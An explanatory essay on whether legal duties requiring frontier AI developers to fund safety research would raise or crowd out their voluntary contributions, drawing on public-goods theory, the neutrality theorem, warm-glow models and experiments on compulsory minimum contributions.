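# Do Compulsory Duties Raise Voluntary Contributions to Shared AI Safety Goods?

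## Shared AI safety goods and the duties that could be placed on developers

Shared AI safety goods are safety knowledge, tools, information or standards that benefit developers and the public whether or not they helped pay for them. Examples include a published method for detecting deceptive answers from a model, a test for dangerous capabilities, and an account of how another developer's safeguard failed. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly decide for themselves how much to spend on these goods.

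If a law made every frontier developer fund safety research, would the developers already funding it give more, the same or less? Legislators now have a reason to ask, because in October 2026 Josh Becker, a California state senator, proposed a Frontier AI Safety Act. It would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

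The idea is a few years older than the bill. In October 2023, a group of prominent researchers called on companies and governments to put at least a third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. Some developers had already made their own promises. OpenAI pledged that year to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human intentions, as Gan (2026) recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

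The effect of a percentage rule depends on the share a firm already gives to safety. Gan models an illustrative lab with an assumed split of compute: 50 percent for making models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Safety takes about 9 percent of that lab's research compute, so a one-third rule applied to research compute would more than triple it. A lab that already gave 40 percent would not have to give more, and the rule would let it cut back to one-third.

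### Public goods and free riding

Economists classify goods by whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep people who have not paid from using it. An oil reserve is both. Ocean fish stocks are rivalrous, but it is hard to keep people from fishing them. An academic journal is excludable because the publisher can limit access to subscribers, but it is not rivalrous because one person's reading leaves no less for others. Economists call this a club good. A public good is neither rivalrous nor excludable, and a stable climate is the usual example.

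*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner institutions, applies these categories to AI. It argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the cost of its safety measures itself but cannot capture the whole benefit. Companies can then free ride, which means benefiting from a shared good while contributing little or nothing to it.

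Suppose a research programme costs $10 million and would be worth $4 million to each of four developers. The programme is worth funding because their combined gain is $16 million, but no developer will pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the other three pay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the resulting underinvestment can persist even when every party recognises the collective benefit, so better information about the risks would not be enough to fix it. If one of the four were much larger and stood to gain $12 million, it would fund the programme by itself and the others would free-ride. The political economist Mancur Olson called groups with such a member "privileged groups". Blomquist and colleagues apply the term to powerful states, but it could equally fit an industry with a few very large firms.

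The cost of research is also hard to share because most of the money must be spent upfront, before anyone knows whether the research will work, and much of the benefit goes to those who didn't fund it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives these as reasons to suspect that exploratory safety research is undersupplied.

Economic theory suggests that AI developers will underinvest in safety, but nobody has yet measured how large the shortfall is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and based its concern on economic theory and studies from other fields. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), again described a market failure, since many harms fall on third parties, and found only limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

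### Who can be kept from using a safety good

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the inputs to safety work from its results. Compute, money and skilled researchers are rivalrous and excludable, but the knowledge they produce often behaves like a public good. There is a wide range between these extremes, and much of the variation depends on the supplier's choices.

Published research comes closest to a textbook public good. Once a lab posts a new interpretability technique (a way to examine what happens inside a model), its rivals can apply it immediately. Intellectual property can restrict this knowledge for a while, but Blomquist and colleagues observe that open preprints and open-source code have historically been the norm in the field.

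Evaluation tools are the tests and software that measure what a model can do and how it behaves. They are non-rivalrous because copying them costs almost nothing, but their owner decides whether they are excludable. A test suite is a public good if it is open source and a club good if it requires a paid licence.

Who learns from an incident report depends on where it is sent. Everyone can read a public report, only members can read one shared within a closed scheme, and other developers learn from a confidential regulatory filing only what the regulator chooses to pass on. The burden on the contributor is also different, because a firm that reports an incident spends little money but may expose itself to embarrassment or a lawsuit.

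Any developer can follow a standard once a standards body has published it, and one firm's use doesn't limit another's. But writing a standard takes scarce experts' time, and so does applying it well. A firm that doesn't help draft the standard saves the drafting time and can still adopt the result.

A firm may also keep a safety method to itself. A trade secret is excludable by design, but the public is safer if the method works, and the damage from failed safeguards may extend beyond the lab's own customers. Blomquist and colleagues leave open how to classify such cases. The classification matters a good deal for counting contributions, because money spent on a secret method makes one firm's models safer without making other firms' models safer.

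If safety work brought developers no private benefit, they would probably free ride and contribute very little voluntarily, but some of it also improves their products. Blomquist and colleagues list reliability improvements and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check) among the areas of safety research closely tied to capability. They regard monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms as easier to separate from capability. Reputation also gives developers a reason to invest in safety. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* pointed out that a company could lose its users' trust by releasing risky models.

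Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models profit-driven safety investment in a supply chain where one company provides a language model and several competing companies build products on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The model provider may invest too little because it is not fully compensated for the value its safety work creates further down the chain. The result is theoretical and depends on the structure Tsoy assumes, but frontier developers are often in the provider's position.

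A duty would apply to firms that already do some safety work for commercial reasons. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns philanthropic and public funders that they may duplicate research companies would do anyway. A legislature faces a similar problem, because if a spending rule accepts any safety work, firms will meet it with the profitable kind first.

### Contribution, participation and conduct duties

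A contribution duty is a legal requirement to spend on a shared good or to pay into a fund for it. Becker's proposed percentage is the clearest AI example. This kind of spending rule doesn't guarantee sharing, because a firm could meet it with research it never publishes. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) considered a broader version, in which regulators could require frontier developers to research the risks of their systems, share the results, and give outside researchers access to models.

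A participation duty requires a firm to join a body or process, such as a standards organisation or an incident-sharing scheme. The AI developer Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the US Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). California has had a reporting requirement since January 2026 (Tam, *United States*). Participation can also involve payment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a law requiring AI firms to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, would in effect push them into a joint venture on safety research.

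A conduct duty governs how a firm runs its own business. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would forbid developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as one of three serious frontier AI bills before Congress, all of which would set up an evaluation regime and give the government power to block dangerous models. Federal proposals therefore lean heavily towards conduct. A conduct duty does not require a firm to contribute to shared goods, but it can still affect them. A firm that must test its models may help to build a common test, or may move staff from open research to compliance.

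### Counting contributions

The floor is the minimum contribution that a duty requires, and a firm's above-floor contribution is whatever it gives beyond that. This must be measured against the same floor before and after the law takes effect. Otherwise, voluntary giving can appear to fall only because the law has made part of it compulsory. For example, if a firm gives $10 million both before and after a law sets a floor of $4 million, counting all of its giving as voluntary before the law but only the amount above the floor afterward would show a drop from $10 million to $6 million, even though the firm gives the same amount. Measured against the $4 million floor at both dates, its above-floor contribution is $6 million each time.

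If every firm complies, a duty can move contributions in three ways. Firms that gave less than the floor fill the gap. Some of them may go past it, which is overshoot. Firms that already gave more than the floor may cut back, which is withdrawal (if they give more instead, withdrawal is negative). Adding these up gives two equations:

**Change in total = gaps filled up to the floor + overshoot − withdrawal**

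**Change in above-floor contributions = overshoot − withdrawal**

The two differ by exactly the gaps filled, so one can rise while the other falls. Suppose firm A gives $10 million a year to shared safety research, firm B gives $1 million, and a law requires each to give at least $4 million.

| In $ million | Firm A | Firm B | Total | Above-floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
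| A trims, B complies | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| A drops to the floor, B complies | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| A holds, B overshoots | 10 | 6 | 16 | 8 |

In the second row, B fills a gap of 3 and A, the most generous developer, withdraws 2. Total safety funding rises by 1, but above-floor contributions fall by 2. Economists call A's cut crowding out, which is a fall in voluntary contributions caused by a duty or by public provision. Crowding in is a rise with the same cause, as in the last row.

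A legislature should worry most about the third row, where the total falls. Firms that comply must each give at least the floor, so the total under the law is at least the sum of the floors. Here that sum is 8, below the 11 that the firms gave before, so the total can fall. With a floor of 6, the sum would be 12 and the total could not fall, whatever A did. More generally, a duty can reduce total contributions only if the floors add up to less than the firms were already giving. A low floor is riskier in this respect, though it is also easier to pass.

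Comparing a firm's contributions before and after a duty takes effect can be misleading, because AI companies have been growing quickly and their safety budgets may grow with them even without a law. The right comparison is with what each firm would have given at the same date without the duty, which nobody observes directly.

The equations suit contribution duties best. For a participation duty, contributions might be measured in staff time or reports filed. A conduct duty sets no minimum contribution to shared goods, so there are no gaps to fill, and it can affect those goods only by changing what firms choose to give.

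### Why the amount is not enough

The table counts every dollar equally, whoever spends it. Whether that is reasonable, and so whether a given row represents a success or a loss, depends on how separate efforts combine into a shared good. Blomquist and colleagues set out several possibilities. Sometimes contributions accumulate, as when many firms help to build a safety assessment standard, and the total is a fair guide. Other problems need a single breakthrough, perhaps in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified). If firm A had the only team capable of one, the $2 million it withdrew may have been worth more than the $3 million that B added under compulsion. In other cases, protection is only as good as its weakest point, so bringing the worst performer up to a basic level of monitoring does more than anything the leader could add.

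A percentage rule also gives firms a new reason for "safety-washing", which Blomquist and colleagues use to mean describing advances in capability in the language of safety. A firm that falls short of the required percentage could relabel an existing project and comply on paper at almost no cost. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and quantify compute, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Some honest safety research also advances capability, so even a scrupulous accountant would struggle to classify it. The independent verification in Becker's proposal would face the same difficulty, because an auditor can check whether a developer spent the required share far more easily than whether the spending improved safety.

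## When a compelled payment replaces a voluntary one

If a developer already gives $10 million a year to shared safety research and must then pay a $4 million levy into a common fund, it can cut its voluntary giving to $6 million. The research still gets $10 million, and the developer is no worse off. Economists have studied this response since the early 1980s, mostly with charities and taxpayers in mind. They can prove that, under certain assumptions, every contributor will respond this way.

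### The neutrality theorem

Suppose five firms each have 100 units to divide between their own business and a shared safety good. Each firm's utility is ln(own use) + ln(total good), so it depends on the total but not on who supplied it. The marginal utility of a unit is 1/(own use) if the firm keeps it and 1/(total good) if the firm gives it away. Each firm therefore gives until the amount it keeps equals the total good.

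If n identical firms each give g, this condition becomes 100 − g = ng, so g = 100/(n + 1). With five firms, each gives 16.7 and keeps 83.3, and the total good is also 83.3. All five would be better off if each gave 50, for a total of 250. No firm gives 50 on its own, because it ignores the value of its gift to the other four.

If the law takes 10 units from each firm and spends them on the shared good, each firm has 90 left and the levy supplies 50. If every firm then cuts its voluntary gift from 16.7 to 6.7, each again keeps 83.3 and the total is again 83.3, so no firm has a reason to change its gift. The levy has replaced voluntary giving one for one. A levy of 20 is more than the 16.7 each firm was giving, so voluntary giving stops and the total rises to 100.

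| Levy per firm | Voluntary gift per firm | Kept by each firm | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 250 |

The result doesn't depend on logarithms or on identical firms. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) proves a general version for transfers of income between contributors. In the proof, each contributor's spending on private goods depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good. Adding up everyone's budgets gives an equation with the group's combined income but no individual incomes, so the total amount of the public good can depend only on combined income. In the example above, moving 10 units of income from one firm to another would cut the first firm's gift to 6.7 and raise the second's to 26.7, and every firm would still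 keep 83.3.

Warr's proof that a transfer of income leaves total contributions unchanged requires that everyone who loses money was already giving at least the amount taken. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019), a review of this literature, explains that contributors find it in their own interest to undo what the government did. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that the model has only one equilibrium and that larger transfers change the total because they change who contributes. The same logic applies to a levy spent on the shared good.

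The levy of 10 reduces each firm's voluntary gifts by 10, which economists call complete crowding out. Each firm still contributes 6.7 above the floor of 10, as it did before the levy, so the total is unchanged. The total would fall only if firms cut their gifts by more than the levy, and in this example they have no reason to.

### Many small contributors

With 100 contributors instead of five, each gives 0.99 and the total is 99, against an efficient 5,000. Voluntary giving is then only 2 percent of the efficient level, compared with a third in the group of five. Adding more contributors hardly raises the total, which stays below 100 however many there are. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately Provided Public Goods in a Large Economy*, found that in theory, when contributors differ, the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows.

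A levy works better in the larger group because its members give so little voluntarily. Taking 2 units from each of the 100 contributors ends voluntary giving but doubles the total to about 200. The same levy on each of the five firms would not change the total.

The model is hard to reconcile with how individuals behave. Some people spend evenings maintaining open-source evaluation tools. Someone who cared only about the total stock of safety knowledge would have almost no reason to do this, since thousands of other researchers could do it and one person's work barely changes the total. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, concluded that the model's assumption that people care about their own gifts only for what they add to the total has untenable implications.

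### Warm glow and the size of the group

In Andreoni's (1990) model, people also get a warm glow, a satisfaction in giving that is separate from the good the gift provides. Paying a tax doesn't produce this satisfaction, so people cut their gifts by less than the amount of the tax.

For example, if we add a small term, 0.1 × ln(own voluntary gift), to the utility of each of the five firms, each gives 23.1 without a levy, for a total of 115. A levy of 10 per firm reduces each gift to 16.5, so crowding out is about 66 percent of the levy, and the total including the levy rises to 132. In a group of 100 with the same preferences, the same levy reduces each gift only from 9.9 to 8.5, so crowding out is about 14 percent.

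Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, explained why crowding out shrinks as the number of donors grows. As more people give, the good becomes plentiful and an extra unit of it matters less to each of them. At the margin, they give mainly for the warm glow, which a tax doesn't affect. In their illustration, where concern for the total had nine times the weight of warm glow, crowding out was 70 percent with one donor, 37 percent with 10, 15 percent with 50 and 9 percent with 100.

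Crowding out can also be complete in a large group. Each extra donor who cares about the total offsets part of the increase the others have left in place, and with enough donors these small offsets can add up to the whole increase. Ribar and Wilhelm showed that this happens, for example, if a donor treats her own gift and the total as perfect substitutes. They also proved that crowding out disappears in large groups if the first dollar a donor gives always brings her some minimum satisfaction, however much of the good already exists. That condition seems reasonable for many volunteers, but it is still an assumption about preferences.

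Ribar and Wilhelm's field evidence fits this. They followed 125 American international relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992 and compared changes in private donations with changes in government funding. They found little sign of crowding out, even after controlling for fixed differences between charities, changes of leadership and shifts in need. Earlier studies of donors had mostly estimated that each extra dollar of government funding reduced private donations by between zero and 50 cents. Donors may come to admire a charity more over the same period that it wins more government money, which would hide some crowding out. The controls reduce this problem but can't remove it.

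Frontier developers are few, so they are close to the five-firm case, in which most of a levy displaces gifts even when firms get a warm glow from giving. Thousands of individual researchers are closer to the relief-charity case. Public money for a tool that volunteers maintain would probably displace little of their effort, provided they enjoy the work or the credit for it. The same sum, raised from five labs and spent on research they already fund, could displace a good deal of their own spending.

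### Laboratory tests

The field studies can't separate motives cleanly, so economists have tested the theorem in laboratories, where they can set the payoffs and the tax. In Andreoni (1993), *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, subjects divided seven tokens between a private and a public good. Given the payoffs, a purely self-interested subject would give three to the public good. Some subjects faced no tax, and others had to contribute a minimum below three, which should not have changed the total under the neutrality theorem. Taxed subjects contributed significantly more in total. Their voluntary contributions fell by about 72 percent of the tax, and Andreoni took this incomplete crowding out as evidence that people get some private benefit from giving.

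Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out, which is close to the neutrality that Andreoni's results had rejected.

*Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* (Chan, Godby and colleagues, 1998; later published in a 2002 article) reports an experiment that helps to explain the disagreement. Sixty subjects played in groups of three, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round. Each subject received 20 tokens per round and had to contribute a minimum, or tax, of zero, three or five tokens. The predicted contribution, including the tax, was five tokens in every case. The actual average was 4.9 tokens with no tax, 5.9 with a tax of three and 6.5 with a tax of five.

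These averages seem to show that about two thirds of each tax displaced gifts, but part of the increase is mechanical. Without a tax, 56 of the 240 decisions were for fewer than three tokens. Raising those to the minimum of three accounts for about half of the one-token rise. For the tax of five, the same calculation accounts for about 1.2 of the 1.6 tokens. In the equations for counting contributions, these amounts are gaps filled, and only the rest is an increase in above-floor contributions.

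After allowing for this effect, Chan and colleagues still found incomplete crowding out with the tax of three but could not reject complete crowding out with the tax of five. Simple warm glow implies the reverse, because the larger tax should have raised total contributions further. They concluded that warm glow, at least in its simple form, did not explain their results.

How people understand the tax may matter more than its size. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014), which also reviews the other experiments, reports that Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) found either no crowding out or complete crowding out, depending on how they described the tax to participants. The theorem assumes that contributors connect the money taken from them with the good it pays for. Faias and colleagues call this "see-through" and note that it leads to neutrality. A donor who thinks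 of the fund's money as somebody else's has less reason to deduct it from her gift. Frontier developers are unlikely to make that mistake, because their finance departments will know what the levy cost and what it paid for. That is a reason to give the high crowding-out estimates more weight for companies.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which they paired each participant with a child whose house had had a serious fire. The participant could give money for the American Red Cross to buy the child books. The experimenters were the only other source of money for that child's books, so they controlled how much others gave. Crowding out was 97 percent when others gave little and 82 percent when others gave a lot. Warm glow implies this decline, which earlier experiments had missed because each measured crowding out at only one level of giving by others. But the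 warm glow was weak. On average, participants were estimated to put less than a twentieth as much weight on warm glow as on the child getting books, and about 9 percent of participants gave for warm glow alone.

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experimental test of Warr's original claim about transfers. An unexpected redistribution within groups did not affect the total contribution, although individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicted. When one person loses what another gains, equally small adjustments cancel out. A levy takes money from everyone at once, so if people reduce their gifts by less than the levy, the total rises. The experiment therefore supports neutrality for transfers, but its individual results suggest that a levy would only partly crowd out voluntary gifts.

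Most of the experiments with imposed taxes found that the tax reduced voluntary contributions by between two thirds and all of its amount. The exception was Eckel and colleagues' study, which found no reduction. The typical reduction is much larger than the estimates from charities, as the theory implies for small groups. However, the subjects in Chan and colleagues' study were students who earned about 21 Canadian dollars each, and none of these experiments involved a company deciding on a research budget.

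### Unequal firms

The theorem applies only if every firm that pays the levy was already contributing at least the amount of the levy. Economists call a firm's choice to give nothing a corner solution, because the firm would like to give less than zero but can't. A levy makes such a firm contribute money it would otherwise have kept.

Suppose one firm has 300 units and four have 50 each, with the original utility function and no warm glow. The large firm gives 150 and the others give nothing, since this already provides more of the shared good than they would have paid for. A levy of 10 per firm raises 50, of which 40 comes from the small firms. The large firm then gives 120 on top of its levy, so its total contribution falls from 150 to 130, while the total from all firms rises from 150 to 170. Gaps filled are 40 and withdrawal is 20, so the large firm's reduction offsets half of what the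 small firms pay.

The small firms are worse off in this example because the extra research is worth less to them than the money they lose. They could gain if there were more of them or if they valued the good more. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Sandler (2000) that moving money from non-contributors to a contributor can make everybody better off, and that this becomes easier as the number of non-contributors grows. A legislature could therefore raise total contributions with a levy that mainly reaches firms that now give nothing, but those firms would have good reason to ask whether they were subsidising the leader.

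### Firms that contribute for profit

The large firm in that example treated money as a household donor would. When others began to pay, it acted as if it had become richer and spent part of the gain on the shared good. A profit-maximising company with ready access to capital would instead fund shared research until one more dollar returned exactly a dollar of profit, and a levy doesn't change that point.

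If that point is at $150 million of research, a fund that supplies $50 million leaves the company to supply the other $100 million, and the total stays at $150 million. The company now pays $110 million, including its own $10 million levy, and the four small firms pay the other $40 million. This is worse than the donor case for anyone who wanted more research, because even money from firms that gave nothing before displaces the company's spending dollar for dollar. The levy raises the total only if the fund is larger than what the company would have paid for alone.

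The conclusion is quite different if a company profits from doing the research itself, through better products or a better reputation. Research by a common fund gives the company neither, so it has little reason to cut its own programme when the fund starts work. These benefits act like warm glow in the model but, unlike warm glow, are a plausible motive for a company. A legislature would need to know how closely the fund's research could replace the company's own. Fundamental work on interpretability that anyone can use may be a close replacement, but research fitted to one company's products is not.

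The form of the duty matters for the same reason. A company allowed to meet the requirement with its own research keeps the know-how, and if it already spends more than the minimum, it can count existing work and change nothing. A percentage rule such as Becker's also differs from the levies in this model, whose size doesn't depend on anything the firm does. If a third of a company's research must be on safety, a company spending only the minimum has to add a dollar of safety research for every two dollars it adds to other research. This makes other research more expensive, an effect the theorem doesn't cover.

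### More than one good, and less than full information

Shared safety work includes many goods, and Warr's proof doesn't directly cover cases with more than one. Cornes and Itaya (2010), whose result Faias and colleagues summarise, showed that neutrality can still hold if some contributors fund more than one good. Suppose one lab funds interpretability research, a second funds both interpretability and evaluation tools, and a third funds only evaluation tools. If the law moves money from the first lab to the third, the first cuts its interpretability funding and the third spends more on evaluations. The second then shifts its own money from evaluations to interpretability, leaving total funding for each unchanged. Earmarking a levy for one kind of research therefore doesn't guarantee more of it. But a levy can't directly displace voluntary funding if it pays for work that no firm was funding,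 such as a shared incident database that no developer would build voluntarily.

Developers also don't know each other's budgets or plans, whereas firms in the basic model do. Barbieri and Malueg showed that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. In the last case total contributions fall, which the basic model rules out. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also depends on contributors ignoring how their gifts affect the relative prices of private goods. That is a safe assumption for someone giving $50 to a charity, but probably not for a few labs that buy chips and hire researchers in the same small markets.

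## How a compulsory minimum changes what willing contributors give

In the neutrality theorem, a firm that expects others to give more gives less itself. But many people, whom economists call conditional cooperators, give more when they expect others to give more. If the people who run frontier developers behave this way, a compulsory minimum could raise voluntary contributions as well as compulsory ones.

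### Assurance and reference points

A compulsory minimum can affect willing contributors in two ways. It assures them that reluctant firms will have to contribute something. It can also become a reference point, because people who are unsure how much to give may use the legal minimum to judge how much is enough.

Suppose three of four developers are conditional cooperators, and each gives $1 million plus three quarters of the average it expects from the other three firms. The fourth gives nothing. The three then give $2 million each, for a total of $6 million. A floor of $1 million makes the fourth firm pay, and the others respond to its payment and to one another's increases until each gives $2.5 million. The total rises to $8.5 million, with $1 million of the increase coming from the fourth firm and $1.5 million from the other three firms' contributions above the floor.

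The three firms might take the low floor as a sign that they have been giving more than they need to, and each cut the fixed part of its giving from $1 million to $0.5 million. Each would then give $1.5 million, and the total would be $5.5 million, less than before the law. Conditional cooperation makes the fall larger, because each firm also cuts in response to the others' cuts.

Some experiments isolate the reference point by announcing a minimum that nobody has to obey. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* (Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt, 2014) reviews several of them. Galbiati and Vertova (2008) had groups of six play repeatedly under a stated obligation, backed only by a small chance of an audit with a modest penalty or reward. Giving declined more slowly when the obligation was higher. Unexpectedly raising the obligation revived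 cooperation, while lowering it did not change the decline. In a later study, the same researchers found that a high obligation raised contributions moderately even when it was only a recommendation. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch (2013) used pairs and saw an increase only in the early rounds. Announcing a minimum therefore seems to have some effect even without enforcement, though it may not last.

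### A low floor and a high floor

*Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level* (Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues, 2016) compared a low and a high compulsory minimum. The subjects were 144 students at Renmin University in Beijing, in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens to keep or give. Each token given returned 0.6 tokens to every member of the group, including the giver, so the giver lost 0.4 while the group as a whole received 2.4. Someone who cared only about money would give exactly the minimum, or nothing if there was no minimum.

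Every subject decided once without a floor and once with one. The floor was 2 tokens for 72 subjects and 7 tokens for the other 72. Half of each group made the decision with the floor first, and nobody learned the result of the first decision before making the second.

Average contributions barely changed under the low floor, rising from 7.58 to 7.69 tokens. Under the high floor they rose from 8.44 to 10.92, a statistically significant increase.

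The average changed little under the low floor because some subjects gave much more and others gave less. Without a floor, 22 of the 72 subjects gave 2 tokens or fewer, averaging 0.36. With the floor, the same 22 averaged 4.50, well above the required 2. The other 50 cut their average from 10.76 to 9.10. Averaged over all 72 subjects, filling gaps up to the floor added 0.50 tokens, overshoot added 0.76 and withdrawal subtracted 1.15. The table repeats the calculation for the high floor and for a second experiment with 96 subjects, in which one randomly selected group member's choice decided whether the floor applied. All figures are calculated from the averages that Kocher and colleagues published.

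| Tokens per subject | Gaps filled | Overshoot | Withdrawal | Change in above-floor | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 2, imposed | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.15 | −0.39 | +0.11 |
| Floor of 7, imposed | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.23 | +0.77 | +2.48 |
| Floor of 2, chosen by a member | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.31 | −0.23 | +0.25 |
| Floor of 7, chosen by a member | 2.67 | 0.73 | −0.50 | +1.23 | +3.90 |

In both experiments, above-floor contributions fell slightly under the low floor and rose under the high one. Individual contributions had a standard deviation of about 6 tokens, and Kocher and colleagues did not test the net change in above-floor giving, so a fall of 0.39 tokens could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the high floor raised total contributions is much stronger.

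Kocher and colleagues suggest that the floors served as reference points. A floor of 2 tokens was far below what most subjects already gave, so it could only pull them down, while a floor of 7 was close to the existing average. However, only 8 of the 72 subjects dropped from more than 2 tokens to exactly 2, and much of the decline came from people who still gave well above the floor.

Another part of the experiment helps separate reference points from assurance. Kocher and colleagues asked subjects how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. Because the question fixes what others give, changed expectations cannot affect the answer. Subjects still responded less strongly to others' generosity with a floor of 2 than with no floor, although with a floor of 7 the response was about as strong as without one. This fits a reference-point explanation,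 but subjects may also have seen less goodwill in others' contributions once part of each contribution was compulsory.

Most conditional cooperators remained conditional cooperators when a floor applied, and few became free riders. Without a floor, conditional cooperators made up 46 percent of subjects in the low-floor comparison and 54 percent in the high-floor comparison.

### People who change their minds anyway

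Part of the overshoot and withdrawal in the table would have appeared even if the floors had not changed anyone's attitude. Suppose two people each give 0 tokens on some days and 10 on others, at random. On the day without a floor, Ann gives 0 and Ben gives 10. On the day with a floor of 2, Ann gives 10, and Ben, who would have given 0, has to give 2. Ann seems to overshoot by 8 and Ben seems to withdraw 8, but neither has reacted to the floor beyond obeying it.

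When researchers sort people by one noisy decision, the low givers tend to give more the next time and the high givers tend to give less. This regression to the mean inflates both overshoot and withdrawal in Kocher and colleagues' data, where only about 40 percent of subjects made the same choice both times, not counting any increase that the floor forced on them.

The net figure does not depend on how the researcher sorts people. Overshoot minus withdrawal equals average above-floor giving with the floor minus average above-floor giving without it, and both averages cover everybody. In the example, Ann's 8 and Ben's 8 cancel, so the total rises by the 2 tokens that fill the gap. The change in above-floor contributions is therefore a better guide than the rise among low givers or the fall among high givers.

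### A floor that reduced the total

Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025), in *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*, ran a newer test with a good that exists outside the laboratory. They gave 309 participants in Brno 1,000 Czech crowns each, about 40 euros, to keep or to spend on retiring European carbon permits. If the researchers drew a stage for payment, each choice in it had a one in ten chance of being carried out. Participants sat in groups of three and knew that the other two would see their photographs next to their contributions. They decided first with no minimum, and then with minimums of 100 and 300 crowns.

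Without a compulsory minimum, participants gave 344 crowns on average. A minimum of 100 crowns reduced this to 320, and a minimum of 300 raised it to 411. The published averages imply that the lower minimum added about 11 crowns per participant by raising contributions that would have been below it, but the amount given beyond the minimum fell by about 34. The higher minimum added about 77 crowns per participant, and the amount given beyond it fell by about 9.

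Of the 309 participants, 226 already gave more than 100 crowns, so the low floor could raise few contributions and left most participants room to cut back. Only 147 gave more than 300. Unlike the students in Beijing, participants who had given less than the floor mostly raised their contributions just to that level. This may be partly because carbon permits returned no money to the group, which gave participants less reason to care whether others contributed.

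All participants first decided without a floor, so some of the decline might have come from deciding a second time. Abraham and colleagues checked this by asking 45 new participants to make the unrestricted choice twice. Sixteen changed their answer, and some said they wanted to make the experiment more interesting. In the list of their answers, average giving above 100 crowns fell by about 4 crowns between the two decisions, compared with 34 when the second decision had a floor of 100. A group of 45 gives only a rough estimate, but repetition probably explains a small part of the decline.

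Expectations may explain more of the drop in giving. Participants who had given more than 100 crowns without a floor lowered their average prediction of what others would give by 20 percent when a low floor was imposed on them. They cut their own giving by about 10 percent, while actual giving across everyone with an imposed floor fell by less than 4 percent. They seem to have expected others to treat the floor as permission to give less. Abraham and colleagues are cautious about whether the lower expectations caused the lower giving, since people who had decided to give less might have assumed that others would too.

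They suggest telling generous contributors, soon after a minimum takes effect, what their neighbours actually give. Becker's proposal includes public reporting of safety spending, which might serve the same purpose for AI developers, but could backfire if the published figures were low.

Other experiments with imposed floors fall between these results. Abraham and colleagues report that floors of 25 to 30 percent of the funds people had available slightly increased total giving in Isaac and Norton (2013) and in Martinsson and Persson (2019), *Public Goods and Minimum Provision Levels*.

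### Floors for unequal contributors

Keser and colleagues tested whether it matters how a compulsory minimum is divided among group members when its total stays the same. In each group of four, one student received 10 tokens per round, two received 15 and one received 20. The groups stayed together for 25 rounds, and each token contributed paid every member half a token. The compulsory contributions always added up to 24 of the group's 60 tokens. The equal minimum was 6 tokens for everyone, the proportional minimum was 40 percent of each member's tokens, and the progressive minimum was 2 tokens for the poorest member, 6 for each of the middle two and 10 for the richest.

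| Floor | Average group contribution, rounds 1–20 | Crowding out, percent of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | – |
| Equal | 38.7 | 90 |
| Proportional | 40.2 | 84 |
| Progressive | 44.7 | 65 |

Only the progressive floor raised contributions significantly above the level without a floor. With ten groups per condition, the experiment could have missed smaller effects of the other two floors.

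Crowding out in this table is the share of the required 24 tokens that did not increase the total. It does not measure how far willing contributors cut back, since some of the required tokens replaced gifts that people were making anyway. Keser and colleagues therefore also measured how much subjects gave of the tokens they were free to keep. The share was 61 percent in groups without a floor, 58 percent with a progressive floor, and 41 percent with an equal floor.

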